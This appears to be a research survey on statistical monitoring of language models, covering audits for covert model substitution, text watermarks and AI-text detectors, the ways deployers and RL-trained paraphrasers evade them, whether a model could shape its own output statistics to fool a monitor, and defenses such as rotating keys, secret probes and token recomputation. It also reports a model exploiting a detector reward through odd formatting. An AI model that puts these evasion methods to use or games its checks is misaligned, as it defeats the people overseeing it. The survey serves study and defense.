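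The auditor runs each task 50 times on the suspect service and 50 times on a trusted reference. The test sums the squared differences between their tool frequencies and, like Model Equality Testing, computes a p-value by shuffling. If the reference chose Gmail 80% of the time and Outlook 20%, and the suspect chose them 60% and 40%, that task would contribute 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, apart from a constant factor. An audit takes 1,000 queries and costs less than $1.

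AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and raised no false alarm when it compared a model with itself. Text-based tests did about as well. Tool choices have an advantage over text because a system prompt changes a model's wording more readily than its preferences among tools. To test this, the researchers gave five small models three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. The models stayed the same, so whenever a test reported that a model had changed, it was a false positive.

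| Test | False positives in 15 trials |
|---|---|
| AgentProv | 1 (7%) |
| Adapted LLMmap | 3 (20%) |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 8 (53%) |
| Model Equality Testing | 10 (67%) |

The difference between AgentProv and the last two tests is large, but the 7% figure is imprecise because it comes from one false positive in 15 trials. Even if the trials were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 32%.

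The researchers also tried to fool AgentProv in several ways:

- **Instructions.** They told GPT-4o-mini to behave like GPT-4o, and in some trials gave it GPT-4o's overall pattern of tool use or examples of its choices. AgentProv rejected it every time. The examples even made its choices less like GPT-4o's.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the tool choices of Qwen2.5-7B in 48 tasks. It passed on those tasks but failed on 12 others, with a p-value of 0.013.
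- **Partial substitution.** GPT-4o-mini passed as GPT-4o when the real model answered half of the requests. GPT-5.4-mini passed as GPT-5.4 when the real model answered 40%.

A deployer could also record the real model's choices for each known task and replay them in the same proportions. No test of those tasks could detect this, so *AgentProv* keeps some tasks private.

The partial substitution results are less reassuring than they may seem, because a deployer that serves the real model for half of all requests still keeps half of the savings from substitution. *AgentProv* points out that serving the real model this often does limit the benefit of cheating.

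The fine-tuning trial supports a limited version of Bruckner's claim, since imitation worked on known tasks but did not carry over to new ones. GhostPrint, however, often passed even on queries it had not trained on. This is probably because a writing style shows in answers to many different questions, whereas a model's preference for Gmail over Outlook is little help in predicting which map service it prefers. The AgentProv trial involved only one pair of models, and imitation might carry over better with training on more tasks.

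### Hiding within permitted variation

A deployer can also cheat while staying within the limits an audit sets for honest companies, if its substitute changes the output less than the permitted configurations do.

Lu and colleagues measured this for coding agents based on Qwen3.5-27B. They defined nine permitted configurations, which differed in sampling settings, system prompt, weight format and whether reasoning was switched on. Three of these configurations changed the agent's behaviour more than any of the three altered models they tested. The altered models were a 4-bit copy, an edit designed to preserve behaviour and a version trained not to refuse requests. On a standardised scale, the three configurations were 4.6 to 13.5 units from the default, while the altered models were 1.7 to 3.1 units from it.

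No single tolerance around the default can separate these two groups. When Lu and colleagues made the tolerance just wide enough to accept all nine configurations, the audit detected none of the three altered models and only 26% of substitutes overall. Three narrow tests (Model Equality Testing, the rank-based test and IRIS) rejected an honest service every time it switched reasoning off.

Tool choices didn't solve this problem either. Lu and colleagues ran their own version of AgentProv in 18 settings, and its false positive rate was significantly above 5% in all of them. The original trials varied only the system prompt, but Lu and colleagues also varied the reasoning mode, the sampling settings and the background information about a project. Even in the default configuration, AgentProv flagged 20% of honest services, so variation between sessions may be part of the cause.

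A model's output can also shift during a long conversation, even when the deployer hasn't substituted another model. Tian found that Gemma 3 27B chose 3 as its "random digit" 94% of the time in a new conversation, but 7 was its most common choice late in a long one. A test based on new conversations flagged the genuine model every time. An auditor testing long conversations has to allow for such shifts, and that allowance can also hide a substitute model.

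API-TAIL shows how a deployer could calculate how many requests a substitute could answer with little risk of detection. For short Qwen responses, the paper's limit is seven unusual responses in 200. Suppose the deployer's own configuration almost never produces unusual responses, and half of a substitute's responses are unusual. If the substitute answers 4% of requests, an audit contains four unusual responses on average and exceeds the limit only about 5% of the time. An auditor who knew the configuration and could set the limit at one would detect the same substitution about 91% of the time.

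A deployer can also look for the permitted configuration in which its substitute most resembles the real model. The substitute's tool use might then fit one permitted configuration and its word choices another, although no honest service would fit both. When Lu and colleagues compared each part of the audit with whichever configuration fitted it best, they detected the 4-bit copy only 67% of the time. Requiring a single configuration to fit all the evidence raised this to 100%.

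Piggyback spoofing exploits the same kind of tolerance in watermark detectors. A detector that still finds the watermark after someone corrects a typo will also find it after someone inserts a "not". Similarly, an audit that tolerates a new system prompt may miss a switch to a cheaper model.

Auditors also disagree about which changes to a model count as substitution. API-TAIL accepts 4-bit weights as an honest configuration, while Lu and colleagues count even the developer's official 4-bit copy as a substitute, so a deployer who switches to 4-bit weights could pass one audit and fail the other.

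## Can a model shape the statistics of its own output?

Unlike a deployer, the model controls only the probabilities it computes for each next token. To influence a monitor through them, it would need the monitor's statistic or a good guess at it. It would also need an estimate of its own normal output, since it can't lower a frequency from 60% to 50% without some indication that the frequency is 60%. It would then need enough control over its probabilities to make the change.

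Some statistics are much easier for a model to shape than others. Qwen3-Max always answered 42 when Bruckner asked for a random number, so another model could pass as Qwen3-Max on that question by doing the same. To pass as a model that divides its answers between 42 and 47, it would have to reproduce the proportions. The statistics a watermark detector measures are harder still to shape, because without the key the model can't tell which tokens the detector counts.

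### Within one text and across separate calls

Within one text, a model can correct itself as it writes, because each new token depends on everything before it. If a user wants half the sentences to start with a vowel and the first three don't, the model can start the fourth with "After". It can't do this across separate calls, because each one starts without any record of the others. For A to appear in 70% of calls and B in 30%, the model has to give A a probability of 70% every time and leave the draw to the sampling software.

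The model therefore doesn't have to produce randomness itself. At temperature 1, it only has to make A's logit higher than B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But the required difference depends on the temperature, which the user or the deployer sets. At temperature 0.5, the same logits would produce A 84% of the time.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight language models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. Across separate calls, all eight almost always gave whichever answer was supposed to be more likely. When the stated probability of "1" was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls, and raising the temperature to the maximum of 2 made almost no difference. In another task, five models had to assign an ambiguous piece of genetic data to gene A or gene B. All five correctly worked out that they should choose A 40% of the time, but they almost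 never chose it.

The models did better when they gave several answers in one call, because later answers compensated for earlier ones. With two answers and a target of 49%, they nearly always answered "0" first and "1" second. Yang and Zhang measured the error of the average answer on a scale where always giving the likelier answer scores 1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this error fell from 0.50 with two answers per call to 0.14 with ten.

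But these answers were too regular to be random. With a target of 15%, ten random draws would contain exactly one "1" about 35% of the time. Most models gave exactly one "1" far more often than that, while Qwen 3 gave none in 98.8% of calls. A monitor that measures only the average could miss this regularity, but one that also measures how much the count varies between calls would detect it.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

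Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same problem in GPT-4o, using 200 separate calls for each target. When they asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, the model answered A every time. It switched to B when they swapped the percentages, so the instruction did affect its answers. It could also follow an instruction to always answer 5. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

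The cause is the gap between the logits of the two most likely answers, which ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 across the targets. A gap of 14 makes one answer about a million times as likely as the other at temperature 1. Getting a 70/30 split from that gap would require a temperature of about 17, far above the service's maximum of 2.

GPT-4o was much better at describing distributions than at sampling from them. On five tasks, the total variation distance between its sampled answers and the target averaged 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the prompt. When it described the whole distribution in one call, the distance was 0.03. However, the prompt had stated the target and the model only had to repeat it, which makes the contrast less impressive.

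In a harder test, the model estimated how Americans had answered 100 opinion survey questions. Its estimates differed from the survey results by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.46 when it answered each question in the role of 100 different people. This doesn't show that a model can predict the frequencies of its own answers, which it would need to do to correct those frequencies.

Much of the difficulty comes from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In three model families, the average distance from the target was 0.19 to 0.20 before this training and 0.34 to 0.54 after it. For OLMo-2, whose developers publish every stage, the distance rose from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44. Further training on text without instructions did not cause a similar rise in a Qwen model. Jang and colleagues suggest that rewarding single answers teaches a model to repeat the best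 one.

### Training a model to sample

If training causes much of the problem, different training might reduce it. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to draw numbers from mathematical distributions. One of their two methods trains the model on the correct probability of every possible next token. For example, to choose evenly among the numbers from 10 to 29, a model that writes one digit at a time should give "1" and "2" a probability of 50% each, and then give each of the ten possible second digits 10%. The other method trains the model on many numbers drawn from the distribution.

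The tests covered 12 types of distribution left out of training, with 1,000 answers per prompt. Both methods reduced the error by a median factor of two to four. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, but some became worse at arithmetic.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model answers the same prompt 64 times, and each answer x receives the reward

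A = 2(q(x) − p(x)),

where q(x) is the target probability of x and p(x) is its share of the other 63 answers. If the target is 70% heads but 90% of the other answers are heads, another "heads" earns −0.4 and a "tails" earns +0.4. Giving all 64 answers one shared score would teach the model nothing, because the training method compares each reward with the group's average.

Arabi and colleagues measured how much farther the model's answers were from the target than a perfect sampler's would be. The first two rows exclude one type of distribution that has many rare outcomes.

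| Targets | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.477 | 0.101 |
| Same types of distribution, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.161 |
| New types of distribution | 0.589 | 0.376 |

This took about one hour on one graphics processor and left the model's scores on two general benchmarks almost unchanged. Supervised training on the target probabilities reached 0.406 on new types of distribution but lowered the same two scores by 10 and 23 percentage points. In a separate experiment, training on urn draws and opinion surveys reduced error on an unseen task about book preferences by 61% to 72%.

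Models can therefore learn to hold a frequency across calls with little training, at least when the answers are short and the target is stated. Neither study trained a model to control a statistic of long texts across calls, such as the average surprisal that API-TAIL measures.

### Outside sources of randomness

A model that can run code doesn't need this skill, because it can write the probabilities into a short program and report the result. Yang and Zhang report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave answers in the right proportions when explicitly asked to use code, but they don't publish the data. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gemini models with access to Python always called its random-number function but usually set no seed. The paper warns that this could make the draws less random. Python normally takes a fresh seed from the operating system, so the missing seed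 matters only if the environment restarts from the same state each time.

According to Baldelli and colleagues, the same paper found that leading models can turn a random number in the prompt into a draw from a requested distribution. Getting the random number remains difficult. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), the model first writes a long, random-looking string and then bases its choice on all the characters in it.

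Combining many characters can cancel out the model's bias toward particular ones. Suppose that each character has an odd code 70% of the time, independently of the others. The sum of five such codes is odd 50.5% of the time, almost like a fair coin. When Jang and colleagues instead told GPT-4o to pick a single random number and apply a sampling procedure to it, the number was biased, so the answers were still 0.48 from the target.

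Both approaches leave traces. A tool call appears in the deployer's logs, and a random string appears in the output or the model's written reasoning. They also work much better for choosing between a few options than for choosing every word in an essay.

### Planting a signal on instruction

Within a single text, models can control some statistics well enough to create a watermark. An in-context watermark is an instruction in the prompt that tells the model to plant the signal itself, so the sampling software stays the same. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests three such instructions:

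- use as many tokens as possible from a list of about 17,700
- prefer words that start with any of 13 given letters
- start successive sentences with letters that spell a secret string.

The detectors for the first two rules compute a z-score, much as a green-list detector does. Liu and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 questions and then trained two of the weaker models. The table shows the share of marked answers that the detector caught at a 1% false positive rate.

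| Model | Token list | First letters of words | First letters of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.0% | 54.9% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.0% | 3.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 94.1% | 99.6% | 98.5% |

Some models could already follow the letter rules without special training. Gemini 3 Pro wrote worse when it did so, and its answers to the word rule had a perplexity of 68, compared with 7 for Claude Opus 4.5. No model managed to follow the token list without such training. The list is far too long to keep track of the way a writer might keep track of 13 letters.

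In the first stage of training, a frozen copy of the model answers the question without the instruction, while software raises the logits of the favoured tokens. The model being trained sees the instruction and learns to produce the same next-token probabilities without the software. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for a high detector score.

The trained model's signal partly survived repeated paraphrasing, as measured by AUC.

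| Rule | No paraphrase | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token list | 0.993 | 0.890 | 0.911 | 0.853 |
| First letters of words | 0.999 | 0.897 | 0.962 | 0.872 |
| First letters of sentences | 0.999 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.796 |

For two rules the AUC rises between the first and second rounds, so small differences in the table mean little. The AUCs also overstate how well the detector would work in practice. At a false positive rate of 1%, a plain paraphrase hid the signal in 37% to 55% of answers. Under the first two rules, as with Unigram, changing one word doesn't affect the checks on neighbouring words.

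Someone other than the user can also give the instruction. According to Liu and colleagues, the machine learning conference ICML used a similar method in 2026 to find reviewers who had relied on a language model. It identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total.

These signals are much cruder than the undetectable watermarks that cryptographers have designed. A text that strongly favours 13 letters has unusual letter frequencies, which anyone could notice without the key.

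### Training against a detector

A model's output statistics can also change without any instruction about them. If a detector supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the model drifts toward text that the detector passes, even without a description of the detector or an aim of evading it.

In *AuthorMist*, David and Gervais (2025) trained six copies of a 3-billion-parameter model to paraphrase AI-generated text, each with a different detector providing the reward. They tested the copies on 300 news summaries that larger models had reworded. The table gives the share of paraphrases that passed as human.

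| Detector used in training | Passed that detector | Passed the other five, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 92% | 69% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 96% | 20% |
| Hello SimpleAI | 98% | 30% |
| Sapling | 98% | 66% |
| Originality.ai | 94% | 95% |
| Winston AI | 100% | 80% |

Success against one detector therefore often carried over to others, but not reliably. The OpenAI detector is a poor test of this because it had classified all the AI-written summaries as human-written before any paraphrasing. After the copy trained on GPTZero paraphrased them, the OpenAI detector classified only 19% as human-written, so in this case the attack made the texts easier to detect.

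Two features of the study make its success rates look higher. The system wrote eight versions of each passage and kept the one with the best detector score, so selection contributed to the result. The study also didn't set the detectors to a common false positive rate. Originality.ai missed 94% of the paraphrases written to evade it, but its AUC was 0.80, so a different threshold would have caught more of them.

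Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) avoided both problems in *StealthRL*. Their 4-billion-parameter model wrote one paraphrase per text, and they set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on 15,310 human texts. Two detectors provided the reward in training, which did not use Binoculars or MAGE. The next table shows how many of 14,656 AI-generated texts each detector caught.

| Detector | Used in training | No attack | Plain paraphrase | StealthRL |
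|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |

The attack worked on both unfamiliar detectors, but it damaged the text. A language model rated the quality of the attack's paraphrases at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for plain paraphrases. The score for whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other, where 1 is best, was 0.32 for the attack and 0.97 for plain paraphrases.

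Binoculars had an AUC of only 0.055 on the paraphrases, which means it nearly always rated them as more human than real human writing. A detector that also flagged unusually human scores could have caught many of them, at least until someone trained a model to produce text that scored in the normal range.

Both studies trained a separate paraphraser. Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, instead trained the model that writes the original text, for a competition in which entrants try to fool detectors they have never seen. The reward came from a substitute detector built to resemble a strong entry from the previous year.

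Before training, the substitute detector classified 1 of 66 texts as human. After training, it classified 39 as human when the model had one attempt and 65 when the model had up to ten. Against the competition's own detectors, the two entries ranked only sixth and seventh. The new texts were shorter, averaging 374 words instead of 551, with a smaller vocabulary and more repeated phrases. The model had learned to produce text that this detector accepted without learning to write more like a person.

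None of these three studies tested watermark detectors. Liu and colleagues tested their in-context watermarks against RLCracker, a paraphraser trained by reinforcement learning to remove watermarks, after giving it 100 marked samples. It evaded the detector for more than 97% of answers but lost much of their content. When they counted only the evasions that kept nearly all of the content, its success rate was 26% to 38%, no better overall than the 37% to 55% for plain paraphrasing.

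### Why a rewarded monitor loses value as evidence

Passing a detector is evidence of human writing only if AI-generated text seldom passes. In the *StealthRL* experiment, the detector MAGE passed 99% of human texts and 15.7% of unaltered AI-generated ones. If half the texts come from each source, a text that passes has an 86% chance of being human. After the attack, 91.1% of the AI-generated texts passed, which lowers that chance to 52% and makes a pass almost useless as evidence. About 90% of flagged texts would still be AI-generated, but the detector now flags only 8.9% of AI-generated texts.

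MAGE never contributed to the reward in that experiment. Setting a monitor aside for testing therefore helps less if it relies on the same text features as the monitors used in training.

Training can also find loopholes in any scoring rule. When Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone to teach Qwen3-14B the sentence rule, the detector caught 99.4% of its answers. The model split words and added odd formatting so that the required letters appeared where the software marked the start of a sentence, rather than learning to write suitable sentences. A person reading the answers would see the problem at once, but it did not show in the detector's score.

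A company could create the same pressure by accident. If it uses a detector to choose training examples, or rewards answers that a judge finds less "AI-sounding", it favours outputs that similar detectors will pass. The detector's later results would then partly reflect this selection.

### Instruction, selection and unprompted behaviour

These experiments all gave the model a goal, through the prompt in the sampling and watermarking studies and through the reward in the detector studies. They don't show whether a model that learned about a monitor from its prompt or training data would try to change the monitor's result without being asked.

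These studies give some idea of which attempts would be feasible. Some existing models can control simple features of a single text, such as the first letters of words. Matching a frequency across calls is much harder for assistants without special training or a source of random numbers. The models in *Failure to Mix* date from 2025, but Bruckner found similar behavior in newer ones. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering could generate its own random string in that reasoning. Imitating the statistics of another model's prose would also require detailed information about that model, and none of these studies tested whether a model could infer it.

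The output alone doesn't show whether a model adjusted it deliberately or picked up the habit in training. The difference could become visible when the monitor changes. The AuthorMist copy trained on OpenAI's detector passed the other five detectors only 20% of the time, and it would need retraining to do better. The Qwen3-14B that Liu and colleagues trained could follow letter lists and secret strings it had never seen in training, because the prompt described them. A model that shaped its statistics deliberately might adapt just as quickly to a new monitor of a familiar kind, once it had read how the monitor worked.

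## What makes a statistical monitor harder to game?

Most of the attacks described so far used something the defender could have withheld, such as a detector's scores, a familiar set of audit prompts or thousands of texts marked with one key. Withholding it makes a monitor harder to game, but also harder for outsiders to check.

### Secret and rotating keys

To steal a watermark's rules, an attacker needs many texts marked with the same key. A company can change the key every month, so that an attacker's estimate goes out of date, or spread its output over several keys. The detector then has to test each text against every key that could have marked it, and each test is another chance for an unmarked text to score high. With one key, a threshold of z = 4 flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. With 1,000 keys, the threshold has to rise to about 5.4 to keep that rate, and a marked text needs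 about 1.8 times as many tokens to reach it. Changing keys doesn't protect against paraphrasing, which doesn't depend on the key.

A secret is also useless if the party under test can obtain it. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) describes this weakness in SVIP, an earlier method for auditing deployers. SVIP trains a small model to turn the served model's internal state into a fingerprint, which also depends on a secret that changes regularly. A deployer may be able to get a client's secret by signing up as a client. SVIP also needs a trusted third party to retrain the small model.

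Signed files don't need a secret detector. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* lets anyone look for a signed credential in an image or other supported file, but it doesn't check text. Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people can't test for the text watermark. The credential is attached to the file, though, and can disappear when someone edits or converts the file.

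### Fresh probes and public tests

In an audit of a deployer, the test prompts serve as the key, because they stop working once the deployer recognises them. Bruckner proposes rewording everyday questions for each audit and using at most a few hundred output tokens. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a deployer could also recognise the auditor's account, internet address, location or pattern of use. The auditor therefore has to vary these too, and obtain reference answers for every new prompt.

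Publishing an audit's prompts lets other people repeat it, which matters if a regulator is going to act on it, but also shows the deployer what it has to pass. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using both public and secret prompts. Anyone can run the public set, while the auditor keeps the secret set and replaces it over time. If the public results stay the same but the secret ones change, the deployer has probably adapted to the public prompts.

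This comparison works only if both sets respond similarly to legitimate changes in the service. Outsiders also have to trust the auditor about the private set. The auditor could reduce the need for trust by publishing a cryptographic hash of the private prompts before the audit and the prompts themselves afterwards. Others could then confirm that the auditor hadn't chosen the prompts after seeing the answers.

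Ristea and Mavroudis argue that no set of prompts can expose a deployer who has optimised its model against those prompts. This is clearly true when the deployer can identify the prompts. With unfamiliar prompts, the deployer has to imitate the advertised model across a much wider range of inputs, which is why *AgentProv* holds some tasks back.

Even an honest service may change before anyone can repeat an audit. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names 69,600 times between March and May 2026, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. They recorded the label that OpenAI returns to identify the configuration behind each response. The most stable name, a dated snapshot, returned 37 different labels, and the least stable returned 223. No label accounted for more than 18.8% of any model's responses.

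OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the label depends on, so a new label doesn't necessarily mean that the answers changed. If a second auditor gets a different result, the cause could be an error in the first audit, a difference in method or a change in the service. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then reversed it within four days, and the model's name stayed the same throughout.

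### Pooling evidence over time

A company that substitutes another model for only a few requests may leave too little evidence for any one audit to detect. Repeated audits collect more evidence, but they also give an honest company more chances to fail. If a test has a false positive rate of 5% and an auditor runs it every week, an honest company has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

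Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, use a running score that avoids this problem. They built it to detect a compromised server that hides data in its choice of tokens, but the method works for any event whose rate in honest responses is known. The score starts at 1, and after each response the software multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q).

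A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, and q is a cautious estimate of how often it occurs in honest responses. The parameter λ controls how strongly the score reacts, and the software sets it using only earlier responses.

Suppose q is 10% and λ is 2. A response with the event multiplies the score by 2.8, and one without it multiplies the score by 0.8. If the event occurs 10% of the time, these factors average 1, so the score does not grow on average. If the event's rate rises to 30%, the score typically passes 200 after about 35 responses.

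Ville's inequality guarantees that an honest service has at most a 0.5% chance of reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5% for the chance that q is too low brings the total to 1%.

In simulations with four models, the monitor detected every attack by an adversary who didn't know the random seed used for sampling. The median time to detection was 6 to 14 responses, and there were no false alarms. An adversary who knew the seed and changed few enough tokens often went undetected for all 250 responses. The guarantee also assumes that the prompts, model and serving software stay similar to those used to estimate q, so the auditor may have to estimate q again after an update.

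### Combining a watermark with an unkeyed detector

Watermarks are weak in predictable text, where some unkeyed detectors still work. Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, combined watermark detection with unkeyed detectors. They tested texts of 100 tokens, half written by Gemma-7B and half by people answering the same prompts. The unkeyed detector in the table is a RoBERTa classifier trained to recognise Gemma's writing, and logistic regression combines its score with the watermark's.

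| Watermark | Accuracy, watermark alone | Accuracy, RoBERTa alone | Accuracy, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 90.4% | 86.0% | 98.3% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 80.6% | 85.1% | 96.7% |
| Green list, δ = 3 | 90.2% | 82.2% | 98.2% |

The benefit was greatest for predictable text. On the 20% of prompts with the lowest entropy, adding RoBERTa raised accuracy from 75% to over 95%. A simpler combination checks the watermark first and runs the slower, unkeyed detector only if the watermark score is low. This typically saved 20% to 40% of the computing needed to run that detector on every text.

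A drawback of combining the scores is that the designer then has to measure the false positive rate on human writing, as with any unkeyed detector.

The combination was much less useful against paraphrasing. After Gemini 1.5 Pro reworded the texts, watermark detection was close to chance. The unkeyed detectors were right about 70% to 80% of the time, and adding the watermark score mostly made little difference. Combining it with RoBERTa did help, by 8 percentage points for Gumbel-max. But Bahri and Wieting had fitted the combination to paraphrased examples, so the defender knew which attack to expect.

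Combining two signals makes a monitor harder to game only if an attack on one leaves the other intact. When Bahri and Wieting replaced random tokens, detectors based on a language model's probabilities failed completely, while the watermarks weakened gradually. But Cheng and colleagues found that a paraphrase guided by an unkeyed detector can weaken both signals.

### Keeping the monitor out of training

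A developer who plans to rely on a monitor can keep its scores out of the training reward and the selection of training examples, but this gives up a signal that might have improved the model. The developer also has to keep out the scores of similar monitors, as the StealthRL experiment showed.

The opposite approach is to train a detector against an opponent. RADAR, one of the detectors that Bahri and Wieting tested, was trained alongside a paraphraser that was learning to evade it. It still wasn't a strong detector in general. Its accuracy on unaltered text from Gemma was 73%, compared with 86% to 93% for the other four detectors. It also caught few of the adversarial paraphrases in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

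### Provenance and privacy

Some people remove watermarks because they don't want others to know that they used a language model. *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers released removal tools within days of Anthropic introducing its text watermark, and that one tool soon had more than 14,000 stars on the software site GitHub. The stars suggest interest in the tool but don't show that it works. Anthropic states that nobody can trace the watermark to a person, organisation or chat. But if a text already has someone's name on it, finding the watermark suggests that this person used Claude.

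Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, argue that precise detection encourages people to evade it. Many regulators only need to know what share of texts comes from a model, so Han and Hashimoto designed a watermark that is too weak to identify a single text:

1. The software writes a complete response and uses a secret key to label it green or red, with equal probability.
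2. If the response is green, the software returns it.
3. If it is red, the software returns it with probability e^(−ε). Otherwise it writes another response and starts again, up to a fixed limit.

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, the software accepts about 37% of red responses, so about 73% of marked texts are green, compared with 50% of other texts. The software writes about 1.5 responses for each one it returns. If 54.6% of the texts in a large collection are green, the estimated share of marked texts is (54.6 − 50)/(73.1 − 50), or about 20%.

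A green label is very weak evidence that a particular text is marked. If 20% of all texts are marked, the label raises the probability that this one is marked from 20% to only 27%.

In tests on collections of 2,000 short web passages, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.0019, or a typical error of about 4 percentage points, so the method would have trouble distinguishing a share of 5% from zero. With 100 essays on the same topic, the typical error was about 11 points, even though ε was 2.

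The protection applies to each text separately. If a person always used the model, someone with the key and 100 of that person's texts would expect 73 to be green instead of the 50 expected by chance, which is 4.6 standard deviations higher. Changing any of the tokens that determine a text's watermark label also assigns a new label at random, so the estimates leave out most edited text. The scheme therefore depends on people having less reason to edit. Han and Hashimoto's experiments measured the accuracy of the estimates but didn't test whether users would behave differently.

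### Recomputing the deployer's tokens

If the deployer cooperates, an auditor can check its actual computation. Sampling looks random, but the software computes its random numbers from a seed. Someone with the same model, prompt, settings and seed can therefore work out which token should have come next. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, turn this into a test:

1. The deployer commits to a model and settings, and the client supplies a seed or the deployer commits to one in advance.
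2. The deployer returns its answer as usual.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. This takes one pass, which is much faster than writing the answer again.
4. At each position, the verifier adds the seed's random numbers to the logits. The token with the highest total is the one the deployer should have chosen.
5. If the deployer chose another token, the verifier records how far its total is below the highest. It averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold.

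Suppose the verifier gets totals of 5.31 for "grey", 5.29 for "overcast" and 1.20 for "purple". A tiny numerical difference could explain why the deployer returned "overcast" instead of "grey", but not why it returned "purple".

A distribution test can only show that a group of answers resembles those of the advertised model, while recomputation links each answer to particular weights and a particular seed. The auditor can also choose which answers to check after customers have received them, so recognising audit prompts no longer helps the deployer. If another model wrote 10% of the answers, a random check of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them. If it wrote 1%, the chance would be only 39%.

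Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models on about a million tokens per configuration. When the deployer was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched. The recomputation test detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. An 8-bit KV cache (the model's working memory) was harder to detect, typically requiring 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The researchers also adjusted the temperature of the altered models to match the originals' average surprisal. A detector based on average surprisal then did little better than chance, but the recomputation test still detected them.

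*TOPLOC* checks the model's internal state instead of its choice of tokens. Every 32 tokens, the deployer stores a compressed 258-byte record of the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer. The verifier recomputes these values and counts how many differ substantially. In Ong and colleagues' tests, honest runs on different hardware and software had at most 28 mismatches out of 128, while runs with a secretly altered prompt had at least 67. A threshold of 38 produced no errors. The difference between 8-bit and 16-bit computation was much smaller, so it may be detectable only if the deployer and verifier use the same setup.

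*TOPLOC* can't verify which model chose the tokens. A deployer could have a small model write the answer and then run the large one over the finished text to produce a valid record. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the financial motive, because the deployer still has to run the large model. But they note that processing finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it, so the deployer could still save some money.

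### Numerical noise and access to the model

Exact agreement is too strict a standard even for an honest deployer. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server is processing together. In Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' measurements on four models, between 0.4% and 1.75% of honest tokens failed to match, and 41% to 87% of honest responses had at least one mismatch.

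A verifier has to tolerate these mismatches, which can mask small deviations. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed for several kinds of hardware, their main score couldn't reliably detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 in one Qwen model. For the same model, one ordinary software package differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit KV cache did. The researchers left that package out of the honest group for their main results, which was a decision about what customers should accept.

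Engineers can remove much of this noise by keeping the order of the calculations the same. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first widely discussed method cut the number of tokens a server could produce by about 61.5%, and later engineering reduced that loss to about 34%. *Vosti* (2026) notes that the serving programs vLLM and SGLang and the company DeepSeek have since adopted related modes. The method in *LLM-42* (2026) saves money by enforcing exact results only for selected requests, such as audits, but the selection could reveal to a dishonest deployer which requests to handle honestly.

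The verifier also needs the weights, the full prompt including any hidden instructions, the sampling code, its settings and the seed. For a proprietary model, only the developer or a trusted auditor could have all of this. Customers of an open model can do without the seed by testing at temperature 0, but a deployer could run the advertised model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at all other temperatures.

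Cryptography could remove the need to share the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation used the promised model without revealing its weights. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the deployer commits to a full-precision model and proves, for selected queries, how far its actual computation deviated from that model. Such proofs have been very slow to generate. Ong and colleagues calculate that an earlier system, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

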